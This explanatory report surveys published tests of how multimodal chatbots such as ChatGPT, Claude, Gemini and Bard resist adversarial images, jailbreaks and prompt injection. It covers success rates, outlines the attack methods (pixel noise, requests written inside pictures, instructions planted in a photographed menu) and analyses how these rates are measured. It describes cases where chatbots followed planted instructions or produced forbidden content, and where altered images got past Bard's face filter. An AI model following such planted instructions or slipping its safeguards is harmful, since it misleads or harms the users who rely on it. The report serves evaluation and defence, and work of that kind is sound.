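# Should providers of multimodal chatbots publish how well their deployed systems resist attack?

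## What does it mean to test a deployed multimodal chatbot against attack?

A multimodal chatbot is a conversational AI product that accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known, and some of them also produce images. People use them to translate a photographed letter or to find the mistake in a screenshot of a spreadsheet. Security researchers test them by sending pictures designed to make them fail and counting how often the pictures work. That count is hard to interpret unless readers know what kind of failure the researchers were trying to cause and which version of the product they tested.

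### How a picture reaches the language model

A multimodal chatbot is built around a language model, a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers). A photograph must also be converted into lists of numbers before the model can use it. In the usual design, described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision encoder extracts features from the picture, a projector converts them into the number format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the converted features and the words together.

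The encoder in Google's Gemma 3, a model whose design is public, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in a 64-by-64 grid. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the whole image becomes 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token corresponds to a square of roughly 56 pixels a side, but it also carries some information about the whole scene because encoders of this type mix information between patches, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

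The visual tokens then join the tokens of the user's question in a single sequence. *LRCP* (2026), which describes this as the design of most current vision-language models, gives the probability of a reply Y as

p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where V stands for the visual tokens, T for the text tokens and yⱼ for the j-th token of the reply. Nothing in the formula gives the typed question more authority than the picture. If a model does treat the two differently, it learned to in training. The picture is often the bulk of the input, too: *AdaptVision* (2025) puts the visual tokens at up to 20 times the number of the others in typical tasks. How closely the big commercial chatbots follow this pattern is partly a guess, since their makers publish little about their architecture.

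### Why pictures give an attacker more to work with

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered or composed so that a model misreads it or breaks its rules. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) gave an early explanation of why chatbots that accept images are harder to defend. An attacker can change text only in whole steps, such as replacing "garden" with "park", which makes the search for a harmful wording slow. Pixels can change by very small amounts, so someone with access to a model's internals can calculate how tiny changes across the whole picture would shift the output, and a person looking at the result may notice nothing.

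Qi and colleagues compared the number of possible image and text inputs. In MiniGPT-4, a small open model, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens and can have about 10^362,507 different values. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^128 combinations. The image count exaggerates the difference, because almost all of those images are visual noise, but it does convey how many variants of one photograph look identical to a person. The researchers' search for a hostile text took about 12 times as much computation as their search for a hostile image with the same objective. That ratio comes from one pair of search methods on one generation of open models, and it may well be different today.

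Qi and colleagues also had full access to the models they attacked, which outsiders do not have for a commercial product. Outsiders usually prepare the image on open models and hope that it also works on the closed one. A weakness that carries over this way is a transferable flaw, and Qi and colleagues found some transfer among the three open models they tried. Attackers can also simply put writing in a picture, a much cruder method that needs no calculation.

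### Three aims of attack

An attacker could do little more to an older image classifier than make it give the wrong label. A chatbot can do much more than label images, so it can go wrong in more ways.

The simplest aim of an attack is to make the chatbot misdescribe an image. In 2023 Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, added faint noise to photographs and got one commercial chatbot to describe a panda's face as a cat's and another to describe a cup of coffee as a watch. Such errors are more serious for a blind user who relies on the description.

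Another aim is to get content that the provider forbids. A user's input meant to do this is called a jailbreak. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, declined to discuss pictures of people, but when Dong and colleagues altered a poster for a pop singer's album, Bard broke that rule by describing the singer's hair, although this harmed nobody.

The remaining case is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the provider. For example, a café menu might include a line of small print telling any AI system to recommend the carrot soup. A customer photographs the menu and asks a chatbot for the cheapest lunch, and the chatbot recommends the soup instead. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inconspicuous instructions embedded in ordinary photographs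 had success rates of up to 64% against GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model.

Usage of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" varies. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection in which the user writes the hostile input. It seems clearer to call an attack a jailbreak when the user writes that input and a prompt injection when someone else does, because the user is the attacker in the first case and usually the person deceived or robbed in the second.

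### What testers count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated aim, as decided by a stated judge, so it depends on what the judge counts as success. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the chatbot misidentified the main object in the picture, not when it got a colour wrong or miscounted objects. For a jailbreak, a person or another model has to decide whether the answer was harmful. Some testers report the share of single attempts that work, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts works. Testers may also draw attacks from a fixed list or use an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

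The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines to answer. A high rate is desirable for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, where testers call it over-refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. An attack can also fail without a refusal, when the chatbot gives a useless or safe answer, so the refusal rate on harmful requests isn't simply 100% minus the attack success rate.

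### The model and the product around it

The base model is the trained model alone. The deployed system is what people meet when they open the app: the base model together with its settings, its interface and the system-level safeguards, meaning the protections that sit outside the model. In outline:

> text and picture → input filter → model → output filter → reply
>
> account monitoring: follows many conversations over time and can lead to restrictions on the account

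In a September 2026 post on its Astra model, OpenAI describes much the same layers: the model's trained refusals, classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact. For ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI describes one monitor that checks all incoming text and images, then the finished image before the user sees it. Either check can block the result.

A provider can also build two different products on one base model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, share a base model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and goes only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Sometimes the reply comes from a different model than the one named on the screen. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic passed questions on some sensitive topics to another model, Opus 5,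 in under 5% of sessions on average.

A test of the base model does not necessarily predict how the product behaves. In a post on defences against prompt injection, Anthropic compared several models with and without safeguards, using an adaptive attacker against a browser agent (a model that operates a web browser for the user). Without safeguards, 12.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. With improved safeguards, the figures were 2.4% and 1.9%, so Haiku, which had looked more resistant, came out slightly less so. That half-point difference may be chance, given samples of two or three thousand attempts, but the models' ranking without safeguards was not much of a guide to their ranking with them.

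Readers also cannot assume that safeguards reduce attack success by a standard amount. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attacks on the browser agent of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In March, it had reported that when the older Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical screen interface, the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Results also keep changing with newer models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against the browser agent of Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. All of these are Anthropic's own measurements, and they concern agents that browse or operate a computer, which differs from a person sending a photograph to a chatbot.

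The safeguards can also fail. Bard's refusal to discuss people depended on a face detector, and the altered album poster got past that detector. A test of the language model alone would have missed this flaw, yet such tests are common. Providers report safety tests of a model in a document called a system card, usually published at launch. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences.

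### The developer interface and the consumer app

Programmers can reach many of the same models through a developer interface, or API, and build their own products on them. The API gives them something closer to the base model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation) and with the prompt written for the consumer app, claude.ai. On plainly harmful requests in seven languages, 96.34% of responses were harmless through the API and 98.54% with the app's prompt, so failures were about two and a half times as common through the API. With the app's prompt, the model also refused more innocent requests, 0.47% compared with 0.09%.

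The system prompt may not explain the whole gap, because the app always ran with extended reasoning on, while the API figure averages runs with and without it. More important, neither configuration included the real-time probes or later monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so even the claude.ai figure doesn't measure the full deployed product.

The API is convenient for outside testers because a script can send thousands of pictures to a named version of a model. Testing the app usually means working by hand on a product that the provider can change without notice. For this reason, Dong and colleagues ran their tests of Bard within six days and recorded the date of its latest update. Frequent updates are still a problem. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*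 (2026), released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with accounts that it judges to be higher risk, so a researcher who repeatedly uploads hostile pictures could end up measuring how the product treats those accounts instead of ordinary ones.

### Who does the testing

Providers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. Its staff can test unfinished versions, including one without safeguards, and can switch protections on and off to see what each contributes. The company has good reason to find flaws before its customers do, but it also has a product to sell and decides which results to publish.

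Providers also hire contractors. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking the safeguards that keep Opus 5 from helping with cyberattacks and completed one of the set tasks, while 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Contractors like these may see a model before release, but the client sets their tasks and pays them, and in this case it also published the findings.

Security firms overlap with this group. Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 collected prompt injections. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a firm needs a reputation for breaking systems and also needs the laboratories as customers. Firms without a contract work from ordinary accounts and can use a well-publicised break to advertise their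 services.

Government institutes that test models have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Opus 5 for its cyber abilities and its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The institute's interest is public safety, but it relies largely on the provider's cooperation for access to anything the public can't see.

Independent academics mostly test what any customer can buy. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for instance, compares seven models from several companies on text, image reading and image generation, with tests in 18 languages. Academics can publish without asking the provider, but they have a bias toward reporting striking successful attacks, which make better papers than failed ones. Consortia fall somewhere between providers and academics. Goel and colleagues wrote their jailbreak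 benchmark for MLCommons, whose contributors include universities and staff of Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. The draft version of the benchmark covers only models with downloadable weights and does not name them.

Most people who can examine the whole product work for its provider or under contract to it, while most of those who are free to publish see it from outside. A provider, an institute or an outside laboratory could release figures for the base model, the deployed system or both. Which results should be made public, about which system, and by whom?

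## What have outside tests of commercial chatbots found?

Outsiders began publishing attack results in 2023, soon after Google let people upload pictures to Bard. Most of the tests come from university groups, and they now cover several generations of products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Hostile pictures worked to some extent against every commercial model in these tests, but their success rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

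### The first tests, in 2023

Dong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, used three open image encoders to alter 100 photographs, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then asked four closed products to describe the altered photographs. They tested Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE Bot between 10 and 15 September 2023, and GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 13 October.

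| Product | Altered pictures misdescribed | Altered pictures rejected | Original pictures misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

The products made almost no errors on the original photographs, so the noise must have caused nearly all of the errors on the altered ones. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the altered pictures because it detected the noise. GPT-4V tended to give a vague description instead, which the researchers think raised its error rate. Pictures that had caused Bard to make errors still did so when the researchers reworded the request. Bard's face and toxicity filters also failed on some altered pictures.

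Using several open encoders made the attack more effective. In a smaller trial with 20 photographs, pictures made with a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, while pictures made with all three fooled it four times.

Besides recording dates and versions, Dong and colleagues linked to their code so other people could check the work. They don't mention telling Google or the other companies before publishing, though someone may have.

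### Choosing what the chatbot sees

In the 2023 tests, an attack counted as a success if the chatbot misidentified the main object. Later researchers tried the harder task of making the chatbot describe a scene they had chosen.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried this with 100 photographs and the same limit on the noise. They report success rates of 95% against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% against o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in text before it answers. The rate was 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle therefore applies to OpenAI's models. When Li and colleagues tried the 2023 method on the same task, it succeeded against GPT-4o only 9% of the time, so attacks had improved a great deal in less than two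 years.

The 95% figure depends on a lenient definition of success. The researchers compared the chatbot's caption for the altered picture with its caption for the target picture, and counted any similarity score above 0.3 as a success. They also gave each target picture a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the description. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures, half of them for 54%, and all of them for 13%. A description that matches half the keywords is still badly wrong about the photograph the user sent, but an attacker who needed the chatbot to make one specific false statement would presumably succeed much less than 95% of the time.

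Lowering the limit on noise also made the attack less successful, more so for some models than for others. With the limit halved, the attack still worked on GPT-4o in 82% of cases but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 5%. At a quarter of the original limit, the success rates were 26% and 1%.

Extra reasoning gave no clear protection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 37% to 35% with its reasoning mode on, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 78% to 81%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason only in text, and the reasoning and ordinary versions have similar visual components. If those components produce the wrong visual tokens, the model will reason about the wrong scene.

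Two papers from October 2026 develop these attacks further. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a highest success rate of 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate was 93% for a variant that sent the target model nothing until the final test. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method consistently beat earlier attacks of this type on both open and closed models.

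There is also some evidence that newer models resist attack better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether small OpenAI models could tell if the picture and caption in an altered pair matched. The small GPT-5 models held up better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

A limited search found no results of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Academics have probably started studying that generation, since *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), an October paper on jailbreaks that use images, cites OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The published tests are still at least a few months behind the products on sale.

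### Forbidden content and planted instructions

Someone who wants forbidden content can often put the request in a picture as writing, without adding calculated noise. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) measured how much this helps. They took harmful questions from a public collection, translated them from English into six other languages, and put each question to three models in every language, both as typed text and as a picture of that text. They also tried both versions with a well-known jailbreak text in front. With 140 questions in each of three samples, they ran 35,280 conversations, all on 14 June 2025. Only one of the models, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, was closed.

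GPT-4.1-mini gave harmful answers to 1% or 2% of typed questions, regardless of language. When the same questions were sent as pictures, the rate rose to 5% in English, 21% in Slovenian and 32% in Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken around Valencia. The refusal rate in Slovenian fell from 79% for typed questions to 54% for pictures. About a quarter of the Slovenian pictures led to an answer that was neither harmful nor a refusal.

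The translations came from software and the researchers only spot-checked them, so bad wording could explain part of the difference between languages. Wording is less likely to explain the difference between typed questions and pictures, because it was the same in both. It seems more likely that the model had learned to refuse these questions when they were typed, but only partly when they were shown as pictures.

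The pattern didn't hold in every case. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 11% of typed English questions and 4% of pictured ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding the jailbreak text to a picture usually made the attack less successful. In Valencian, for example, the success rate dropped from 32% to 21%. Derner and Batistič think the familiar text may sometimes have triggered the model's safety training.

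In June 2026 Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, ran a much larger test. They are based at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and a company called HikmaAI. Using five existing families of attack, they produced 47,524 hostile combinations of picture and text on six open models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. They then tried a fixed sample of 1,100 from each family on nine open models and six closed ones, reaching the closed models through developer interfaces. The closed models gave these average success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

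| Attack family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP (one exchange) | 16 | 49 | 8 | 44 | 39 | 38 |
| IDEATOR (several exchanges) | 30 | 38 | 9 | 33 | 26 | 53 |
| MML (request inside the picture) | 76 | 85 | 56 | 3 | 15 | 43 |
| FC Attack (request inside the picture) | 61 | 71 | 71 | 63 | 67 | 37 |
| CSDJ (request inside the picture) | 79 | 83 | 78 | 75 | 78 | 66 |

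Attacks that put the request inside the picture were generally the most effective, which fits the results for GPT-4.1-mini. The CSDJ family succeeded at least 66% of the time against every closed model. MML's success rate varied far more, from 3% to 85%.

An overall average can hide large changes between models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, MML went from 56% to 3% and BAP went from 8% to 44%, but the plain average over the five families only moved from 44% to 43%. For Opus 4.8 it was 45%. A customer who knew only the average could not tell that the weak spots had moved. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in all five families.

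The closed models had no clear advantage over open ones. FC Attack worked on Google's open Gemma 4 only 19% of the time, less often than on any of the closed models, but MML worked on it 96% of the time.

All of these rates depend on one automated classifier, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. Gallivanone and colleagues also found that recent models seldom comply outright. Harmful material more often appears in a long, otherwise harmless answer, so a model that tends to give long answers has more opportunities to fail. Some requests produced an empty reply, most likely because of a provider's filter, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks. The Claude models returned far more empty replies than the GPT models did.

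In a side experiment on the nine open models, translating attacks into a less common language did not always help the attacker. Translation into Turkish raised the attacks' success rate against Gemma 4 from 46% to 58%, but cut it from 60% to 14% against DeepSeek-VL2. The researchers' explanation is that translation helps an attacker only if the model still understands the request.

*MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark from August, reports much lower figures for at least one OpenAI model. Its average attack success rates range from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, an open model. The two projects used different attacks and scoring, which probably explain more of the gap between about 2% for GPT-5 and 38% to 85% for GPT-5.5 than any change in the models. Both projects found that requests about cybercrime and economic crime succeeded more often than requests about physical harm.

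Outside testers have paid less attention to instructions that a third party plants in a picture, at least for ordinary chatbots. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) made such instructions hard for people to notice, and their method beat earlier ones on several closed models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that, with an agent that reads chat messages, planted text alone never worked on GPT-5.5, while text and images together worked 90% of the time.

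### Why a misdescription may transfer where a jailbreak does not

The calculated noise used in the misdescription attacks above transfers from open models to closed ones, but image jailbreaks may not. The best evidence that they don't is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025). Three Anthropic researchers co-wrote the paper.

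The researchers tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves. For each attack, they calculated one picture meant to make a model answer any harmful question helpfully. Claude 3 Opus then scored whether the answers were both harmful and useful. The picture always worked on the model they had calculated it against, but it had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Pictures calculated against eight models at once worked on all eight but had no effect on models outside the group.

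Attacks transferred to some extent between near-copies of a model. In one experiment, the models differed only in that some had extra training data. The attack raised those models' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model attacked directly. Further training weakened the effect. A picture that succeeded against a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score only to about 40% after three passes, from about 30% with no attack. Attacking eight near-copies together brought most of the remaining targets close to the maximum score. But someone attacking a commercial product normally has no near-copies of it to practise on.

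A misdescription carries over when a jailbreak doesn't, perhaps partly because the two attacks have to affect different components. In the earlier formula p(Y | V, T), an attacker who wants a misdescription only has to corrupt V, the visual tokens. The language model can then accurately describe tokens that represent the wrong scene. Safety training is also no obstacle, because a wrong description of a castle looks as harmless as a right one.

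An attack built on one model can work on another if their image encoders represent pictures in similar ways. In 2023, Dong and colleagues found that an attack designed against image encoders alone fooled Bard with 22% of pictures, while one designed against whole open chatbots, including their language models, fooled it with only 10%. They suggest this is because image encoders resemble one another while language models differ a lot.

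A jailbreak is more difficult because V has to make the language model produce a reply that its training has made unlikely. A picture that does this with one language model may not work on another. The connection between the encoder and the language model also seems to matter. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two models with the same starting components, one trained in a single stage and the other in two, with the connecting part trained first. A picture that jailbroke the single-stage model had no effect on the other, and even attacking eight near-copies together didn't help.

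Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that attacks transfer poorly because there are so many possible pictures. An image of the size they used can take about 10^2,000,000 different values. If a huge number of those would break any given model, a search will quickly find one, but there's little reason to expect that image to also break a model left out of the search. In support of this, breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one. Qi and colleagues used a similar count to explain why it's easier to attack with pictures than with text.

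These findings don't prove that jailbreaks from calculated noise can't transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim this. They tested only open models and lacked the computing power for more elaborate searches.

The jailbreaks in *PHANTOM* did carry over from open models to closed ones, but three of the five families put the request inside the picture in readable form. Any model that can translate a photographed letter can also read such a request, so these attacks exploit an ability that all the products advertise and don't depend on how one encoder turns pixels into numbers. BAP is harder to classify, because each attack combines a hostile picture with hostile text and the published rates don't separate the two.

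### From weakness to harm

One repeatable success is enough to show that a weakness exists. The evidence for misdescription and for writing in pictures goes well beyond that, because separate groups found these weaknesses with different methods, in models from several providers, over three years. There is much less evidence that someone could break a closed product with calculated noise alone.

These tests hardly measure how much the attacks harm people. In the misdescription studies, researchers sent their own pictures to a model and read the reply. Dong and colleagues describe the task as "not very harmful in some sense", though a false description of a medicine label could hurt somebody who relied on it. None of the studies followed real users to see whether this happens, or tested whether the noise survives when somebody photographs a screen or a printed page.

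The meaning of a jailbreak success rate depends largely on what the test treats as harmful. The largest category in *PHANTOM*, with 1,593 of the 7,826 requests, covers risky medical, legal and financial advice and psychological manipulation. Other categories include malware, trademark misuse and the grooming of children. A 40% success rate could mean many poor answers about medication or a few usable instructions for a serious crime, which would matter in very different ways. The classifier labelled answers as harmful or not, but didn't check whether they were correct or whether the same information could be found with a search engine.

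The tests also provide little evidence of what would happen to an attacker who used the consumer product day after day. Gallivanone and colleagues used developer interfaces, as did Derner and Batistič. Some filters were probably active there, as the empty replies suggest, but a one-off batch of requests can't show whether, or how soon, account monitoring would have caught a persistent attacker. Providers can check their own records for this, and for signs that anyone has used such pictures against real customers, but outside researchers have no comparable records.

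## Can attack success rates be compared between products?

Success rates in outside tests run from about 1% to over 95%, but many product rankings based on them are weaker than they look. A success rate depends on the attack, the requests the testers chose, the number of attempts, the judge, the treatment of refusals, and the version and interface tested. Changing any one of these can move the figure by more than the gap between two products. Readers still naturally use the rates to rank products, as Dong and colleagues did when they called Bard the most robust of the four chatbots they tested in 2023.

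In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, liken comparing attack success rates to comparing results from drug trials. Nobody would prefer a new drug because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The researchers argue that success rates should be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. They find that well-known jailbreak studies often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

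### What 100 pictures can show

Bard misdescribed 22 of 100 altered photographs and Bing Chat misdescribed 26. A different 100 photographs would have given somewhat different counts, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96. It gives about 15% to 31% for Bard and 18% to 35% for Bing Chat, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The four-point gap has an interval of its own, from about 8 points in Bing Chat's favour to 16 in Bard's, if one treats the two samples as unrelated. These figures don't establish which product was more robust. Bard's lead over GPT-4V (36% to 55%) and ERNIE Bot (78% to 91%) is too large to put down to chance.

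Both chatbots received the same 100 pictures, so a paired test would be better. It ignores pictures that had the same result on both products and counts how many of the rest fooled each one. The published totals don't give those counts, but the most one-sided result they allow is four pictures that fooled only Bing Chat and none that fooled only Bard. If the products were equally robust, four such pictures would all fool the same product one time in eight, and researchers usually require a chance of one in twenty or less. So an exact paired test couldn't have separated Bard from Bing Chat either. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of four percentage points, testers would need roughly 1,800 pictures per product, or fewer if they paired the results.

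Small samples also limit what a perfect score can show. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the product will face. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, so a lenient judge or a badly chosen set of requests can shift the whole interval away from the true rate.

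### Rejected pictures

Bing Chat refused to process 30 of the altered photographs and Bard refused 5. Leaving out those refusals raises the attack success rate to 37% (26 of 70) for Bing Chat and 23% (22 of 95) for Bard, so the gap grows from 4 points to 14 even though the chatbots' responses are the same.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often a hostile picture leads to a false description should count all 100 pictures. A blind user deciding whether to trust a description needs the rate among pictures that the chatbot agreed to describe. But those rates, 23% for Bard and 37% for Bing Chat, aren't directly comparable, because the 95 pictures that Bard accepted are not the same set as the 70 that Bing Chat accepted.

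The rejection rate on ordinary pictures matters too. Bing Chat rejected only 1 of the 100 unaltered photographs, which suggests that its noise detection caused ordinary users little trouble.

Jailbreak tests raise the same difficulty. Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty replies as failed attacks. If they had dropped those replies as technical errors, the same data would have given higher success rates against Claude.

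### One attempt or fifty

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A provider could correctly publish 2% and an outside tester 64% for the same product and attack.

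But attempts are often not independent. The 2% is usually an average over many requests, some much easier to get answered than others. If two requests out of 100 always work and the other 98 never do, the average is 2%, and after 50 attempts at each request, still only 2% of them have succeeded at least once. If ten of the 100 requests each have a 20% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is again 2%, but about 10% of the requests succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

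*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own probability of success. In its analysis, the simple formula fits an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for each attempt. For an attacker who keeps trying the same request, the result depends on how much these probabilities differ.

A real attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. The formula probably overstates the chances of an attacker whose account the provider suspends after ten tries. Repeating an input gains nothing if the model always gives the same reply to it.

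Differences in the number of attempts have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, on the same open model. The study drew 392 responses to each request for its own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but drew only one for the older method. With 392 draws, a request that has a 1% chance of success per draw will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

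They also adjusted a small Llama 2 model's settings to make its replies more random, then sent it 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with 50 harmful requests. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times in the same words, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The share was about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

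Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many answers and separate searches each attack was allowed. On the open model Vicuna, one attack led another by 64% to 32% before the change and trailed it by 16% to 66% afterward. They tested small open models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial products, but the arithmetic applies to any chatbot whose replies vary.

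Testers can also require an attack to succeed more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers counting a request as broken only if every attempt works. An attack with a 90% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly work at least once in five independent attempts, but it would work all five times only 59% of the time. Counting any success makes sense when one leak is enough to cause the harm, while the stricter rule is better for testing whether an attack is reliable.

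### Who decides that an attack worked

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, collected 1,445 harmful questions and scored the replies with two automatic judges. One judge was a search for stock refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", which counted an attack as successful if none of them appeared. The other was Llama Guard, a language model from Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. These are the success rates for three of the models, with the questions sent plainly and with FigStep, an attack that puts the question in a picture as writing:

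| Model | Llama Guard, plain | Llama Guard, FigStep | Refusal phrases, plain | Refusal phrases, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.00% | 0.07% | 9.11% | 8.73% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39% | 14.52% | 23.45% | 92.71% |
| Fuyu | 8.66% | 34.90% | 99.93% | 100% |

FigStep's success rate against GPT-4V is 0.07% (about one question) or 8.73%, depending on which judge scores the responses. Against Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, it is 14.52% or 92.71%. GPT-4V is more resistant under both judges, but by very different margins. A reader who found 8.73% for GPT-4V in one paper and 14.52% for Qwen-VL-Chat in another might think the two models were almost equally resistant.

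The results for plain questions, asked without an attack, help explain the difference. By the refusal-phrase count, GPT-4V did slightly worse on these than under attack, so the 8.73% is not evidence that FigStep worked. Fuyu, another open model, was counted as failing on 99.93% of plain questions, but Llama Guard classified only 8.66% of its answers as unsafe. Presumably Fuyu often gave useless or harmless replies that contained no refusal phrase. The phrase search can also count harmful answers as refusals, because its list includes "I must" and "harm reduction", and a harmful answer containing either would match.

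Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap on text-only models. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by searching the replies for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed by hand from one target model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

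A language model is usually a better judge than a list of phrases, but its mistakes can still make equally safe products look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where h is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks on two products truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each product's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of one product's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the figures for the other product are 90% and 30%. The judge's overall accuracy, which is the number that papers tend to quote, would not reveal the problem.

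A gap in attack success rates between two products can come from errors in judging their responses. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Gallivanone and colleagues did not check their classifier, so its errors may also explain some of the gaps they found between Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

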